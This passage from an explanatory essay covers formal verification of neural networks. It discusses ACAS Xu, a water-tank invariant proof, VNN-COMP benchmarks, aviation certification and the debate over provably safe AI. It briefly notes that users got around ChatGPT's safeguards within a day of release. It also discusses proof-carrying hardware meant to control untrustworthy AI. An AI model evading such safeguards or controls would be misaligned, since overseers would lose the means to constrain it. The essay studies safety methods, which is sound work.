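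*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) analysed the whole loop, in which the network gives advice, the aircraft move, and the network receives new measurements. It found encounters that end in collisions, even though it assumed conditions easier than real ones, including perfect sensors, aircraft that follow advice instantly and an intruder that only flies straight.

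### Safety at every later step

A proof can cover a whole series of decisions if it identifies a region that the system never leaves. Consider a tank that overflows when the water level exceeds 10. Up to 1 unit of water flows in each minute, and a controller drains 1 unit a minute whenever the level is above 8. Call every level up to 9 safe. Two facts are then enough:

1. No safe level is an overflow, since 9 is less than 10.
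2. A safe level is always followed by another safe level. From 8 or below, the water can rise to at most 9. From between 8 and 9, the inflow is at most 1 and the drain removes 1, so the level does not rise.

If the tank starts at a safe level, it can never overflow. The proof directly covers only the next minute, but its conclusion holds for every later minute.

In VNN-COMP's cersyve benchmark, verifiers must prove these two facts for neural networks. Each network combines a controller, a model of how the system moves, and a network called a safety certificate, which marks the system's safe states. The full set has nine control tasks, with states described by two to six numbers. Ladner and colleagues point out that the properties must hold throughout a bounded state space, whereas robustness proofs for MNIST cover only small regions around examples.

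The best tools in the 2026 competition proved six of the 12 instances and found counterexamples to the other six. The split is probably even because the benchmark includes an initial and a refined certificate for each task. *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2024) introduced the benchmark and produced verified certificates for all nine tasks.

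Work on digits may have helped here indirectly. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT settled all 12 instances using bounding and search methods that researchers developed partly on image classifiers. Better tools can contribute to safety even if nobody needs the digit proofs.

These proofs still depend on the model of how the system moves. If the inflow to the tank is really up to 1.1 units a minute, the level can rise from 9 to 9.1, and after 11 minutes it can pass 10. The original proof remains correct for the tank as modeled, but it does not apply to the real one. *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function* acknowledges that verification has to allow for errors in learned models of motion before anyone applies the method to real tasks.

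Another competition benchmark deliberately makes this substitution, replacing the equations for a flying drone with a small network trained to imitate them, so that verifiers only have to handle ReLUs. This makes the task practical, but the proof applies to the network rather than to the equations it imitates. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) describes the same limit for model checking, an older technique whose guarantees hold for the model and not for the original system.

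### The rest of the system

A cheque reader also needs software that finds each digit in a scan, cuts it out, scales it and centres it. More software turns the network's ten scores into a digit and the digits into an amount. Cordeiro and colleagues write such a system as

answer = u(f(e(object)))

where e converts the real object into numbers, f is the network and u converts its output into something the program can use. Most verifiers check only f. If e supplies pixel values from 0 to 255 to a network that expects 0 to 1, the reader may fail on every cheque while all its proofs remain correct.

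The conversion can also turn a small change into a large one. If the software centres digits by their centre of gravity, as in MNIST, a smudge on a few pixels of the scan can shift the whole digit and change many pixels by more than ε.

Some tools, such as Vehicle, try to connect the parts. Vehicle is a language for writing properties of networks. It can pass a verified property to Agda, a proof assistant, where an engineer can use it in a proof about the larger program. Such a proof could cover the calculations in e and u, but not dirt on the scanner or a customer's unusual handwriting.

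Spaceflight illustrates how much risk can remain after software is verified. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) discusses the software of the Perseverance Mars rover, which engineers checked with a formal tool called PropCheck. The tool ruled out certain failures inside the software, but not a faulty transistor or a bad landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%. That would be a valuable improvement, but it would not amount to proof that a mission is safe.

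### How aviation uses formal evidence

Urban and Miné explain that the aviation standard DO-178C and its supplement DO-333 already allow developers to use sound formal methods as evidence when certifying ordinary software. If developers prove a property for source code, they must also show that the translation to the compiled program is reliable before claiming that the property holds there.

Developers therefore combine tools that cover different gaps. Astrée proves that programs of up to a few million lines contain no errors such as invalid memory access. Frama-C proves that individual functions meet their specifications, and in one account automatic solvers handled 95% of the necessary steps. CompCert, a compiler with its own correctness proof, ensures that the compiled program behaves like its source code. Frama-C and CompCert each rely on assumptions that Astrée can check.

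Neural network verification has no equally complete chain, since most verifiers do not check the program that runs the network on the aircraft. The larger gap is earlier in the chain, where an image-recognition network often has only examples instead of the written requirement that a function in ordinary flight software normally has.

Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft equipment, proposed a competition benchmark with examples of useful requirements. The benchmark's three networks estimate how much longer a mechanical part will last, using sensor readings taken during flight. One kind of property limits how far the estimate may change when up to 16 readings vary by as much as 40%. Another requires the estimate to move in the right direction as readings change, and a third requires it to fall in an expected range under stated conditions.

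Seven tools settled all 62 instances in 2026, proving 45 and finding counterexamples for 17. Current verifiers can therefore handle these networks, though the first two kinds of property still apply only around randomly chosen test points. The proofs also cannot show that the sensors work or that mechanics will act on the estimate.

Collins and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published ForMuLA, a joint report on formal methods for learned software, in April 2023. The competition benchmark cites it when explaining that developers should check the correctness and robustness of trained networks to help show that they have no unintended functions. This is a more modest goal than proving an aircraft safe. ISO/IEC 24029-2, a standard also from 2023, describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. Developers who follow it still need separate evidence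 that robustness addresses the hazards of their particular system.

### Should advanced AI come with a guarantee?

Dalrymple and colleagues want much stronger guarantees for future AI systems. They propose combining an AI with three other parts. A world model describes how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a proof or a limit on the probability of harm. Dalrymple's coauthors include Christian Szegedy, who helped discover adversarial examples, and Clark Barrett, who helped create Reluplex.

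A digit verifier doesn't need a world model, because local robustness relates only inputs to outputs. But safety often concerns outcomes, as Dalrymple and colleagues note. A verifier can show that the label stays 5, but whether a customer loses money also depends on what the bank does with the label. The water tank is a small example with all three parts: a model that limits the inflow, a specification that forbids an overflow, and a two-step argument that connects them.

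They argue that testing alone cannot give enough confidence in powerful systems. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later reduced the rate to below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports better theory but not formal proofs specifically, since, as Dickson points out, structural engineers' models estimate failure rates and don't provide guarantees.

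In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) go further and call mathematical proof the only path to guaranteed control of highly capable AI. They want computer chips that run a program only if it comes with a proof that it meets its specification. A checker can verify such a proof even if the AI that wrote it is untrustworthy. They would apply similar rules to drones, laboratories and machines that make DNA.

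#### Can anyone write the specification?

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that specifications become harder to write as systems become more general. To prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, someone must define harm and model what people might do with the advice. A narrower rule would forbid advice that the chatbot itself believes is harmful, but researchers would then need a reliable way to read its beliefs.

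DNA machines have become a test case in the debate. Tegmark and Omohundro want systems that produce only designs proved safe for humans. Dickson replies that precisely predicting a new virus's effects would require simulating the roughly 36 trillion cells of a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

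A reader of Dickson's essay objected that a narrower guarantee would be enough, such as a proof that a machine cannot make certain known pathogens. That is much more practical, because a program can compare an order with a list. But it doesn't cover unlisted dangerous sequences, just as local robustness doesn't cover digits that nobody chose to check. The critics are right about the broad guarantee, but the narrow one could still prevent real attacks.

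#### Can anyone model the world?

Hatfield-Dodds argues that a world model doesn't solve the problem, because someone must still show that the model matches reality. He would rather researchers spent the time directly examining what could go wrong.

Dalrymple and colleagues have several replies. One is that the guarantee can include the model's own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most q at each step, a system proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

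(1 − q)ⁿ

This makes the assumption explicit, but also shows how demanding it is. With q = 0.001, the guarantee falls to about 37% after 1,000 steps. Keeping it at 99.9% over the same number of steps would require q to be about one in a million, with evidence to support that figure.

They also suggest modelling people by a set of possible actions instead of predicting what each person will do. The verifier must then show that the system is safe whichever of these actions people choose, just as the tank's proof covers any inflow up to 1. If the set is too small, it may miss real behaviour, but if it is too large, every useful action may look unsafe. For example, if a pedestrian could step out at any moment, it may be impossible to prove that a moving car will never hit one.

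Another reply is that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans must predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This argument is weaker than it looks because a safety proof has to cover every plan that might work, not just the one an attacker needs. The AI's knowledge may also be in a form that people cannot inspect.

Their most general reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a persuasive argument for building models, but it does not show that any particular model is accurate enough to support a guarantee.

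#### Verifying programs instead of networks

Hatfield-Dodds also thinks it is impossible to reason about the weights of large models with formal tools, and Huang and colleagues expect methods that work from the weights to fail in practice on language models. Tegmark and Omohundro largely agree. They expect that most powerful programs with proofs will not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models are too messy. Instead, neural networks would discover useful methods and then write them as ordinary programs.

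In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark uses "vericoding" to mean that a person writes a specification, an AI writes both the program and a proof that it meets the specification, and a small checker examines the proof. In the experiments he reports, AI systems succeeded on 27% of tasks in the language Lean, 44% in Rust and 82% in Dafny. When people supplied the program and the AI only had to prove it correct, the success rate rose from 68% to 96% in a year. A failed attempt wastes time but doesn't reduce safety, because the checker rejects bad proofs. Safety depends on whether the person specified the right requirements.

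Another talk, *Provably Safe AI*, describes a network that had learned to add. Researchers used an automatic method to analyze the network and produce a Python program that did the same job. They then proved in Dafny that the program adds any numbers correctly, not just those used in training. For this task, the verified program replaced a network that nobody could fully check.

Hatfield-Dodds supports writing more verified software but doubts that it can replace work on the safety of general AI. He expects programs with explicit rules to perform worse than machine learning at the tasks where machine learning is best. He adds that a safe tool can easily become part of something less safe. If someone repeatedly queries it for the best next action and sends the answers to a robot, they have built an agent whose effects the original proof may not cover. Tegmark and Omohundro would want the robot's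 hardware to require its own proof, but they acknowledge that this requires global standards.

A proof can't show that a digit classifier reads handwriting correctly, because there is no exact definition of a handwritten 7 to compare it with, as there is for addition. An AI could turn the classifier into a readable program, and a verifier could prove that the program gives the same answers as the network or that small pixel changes don't alter its answers. But a bank would still have to test the program on customers' cheques to find out whether it reads them correctly.
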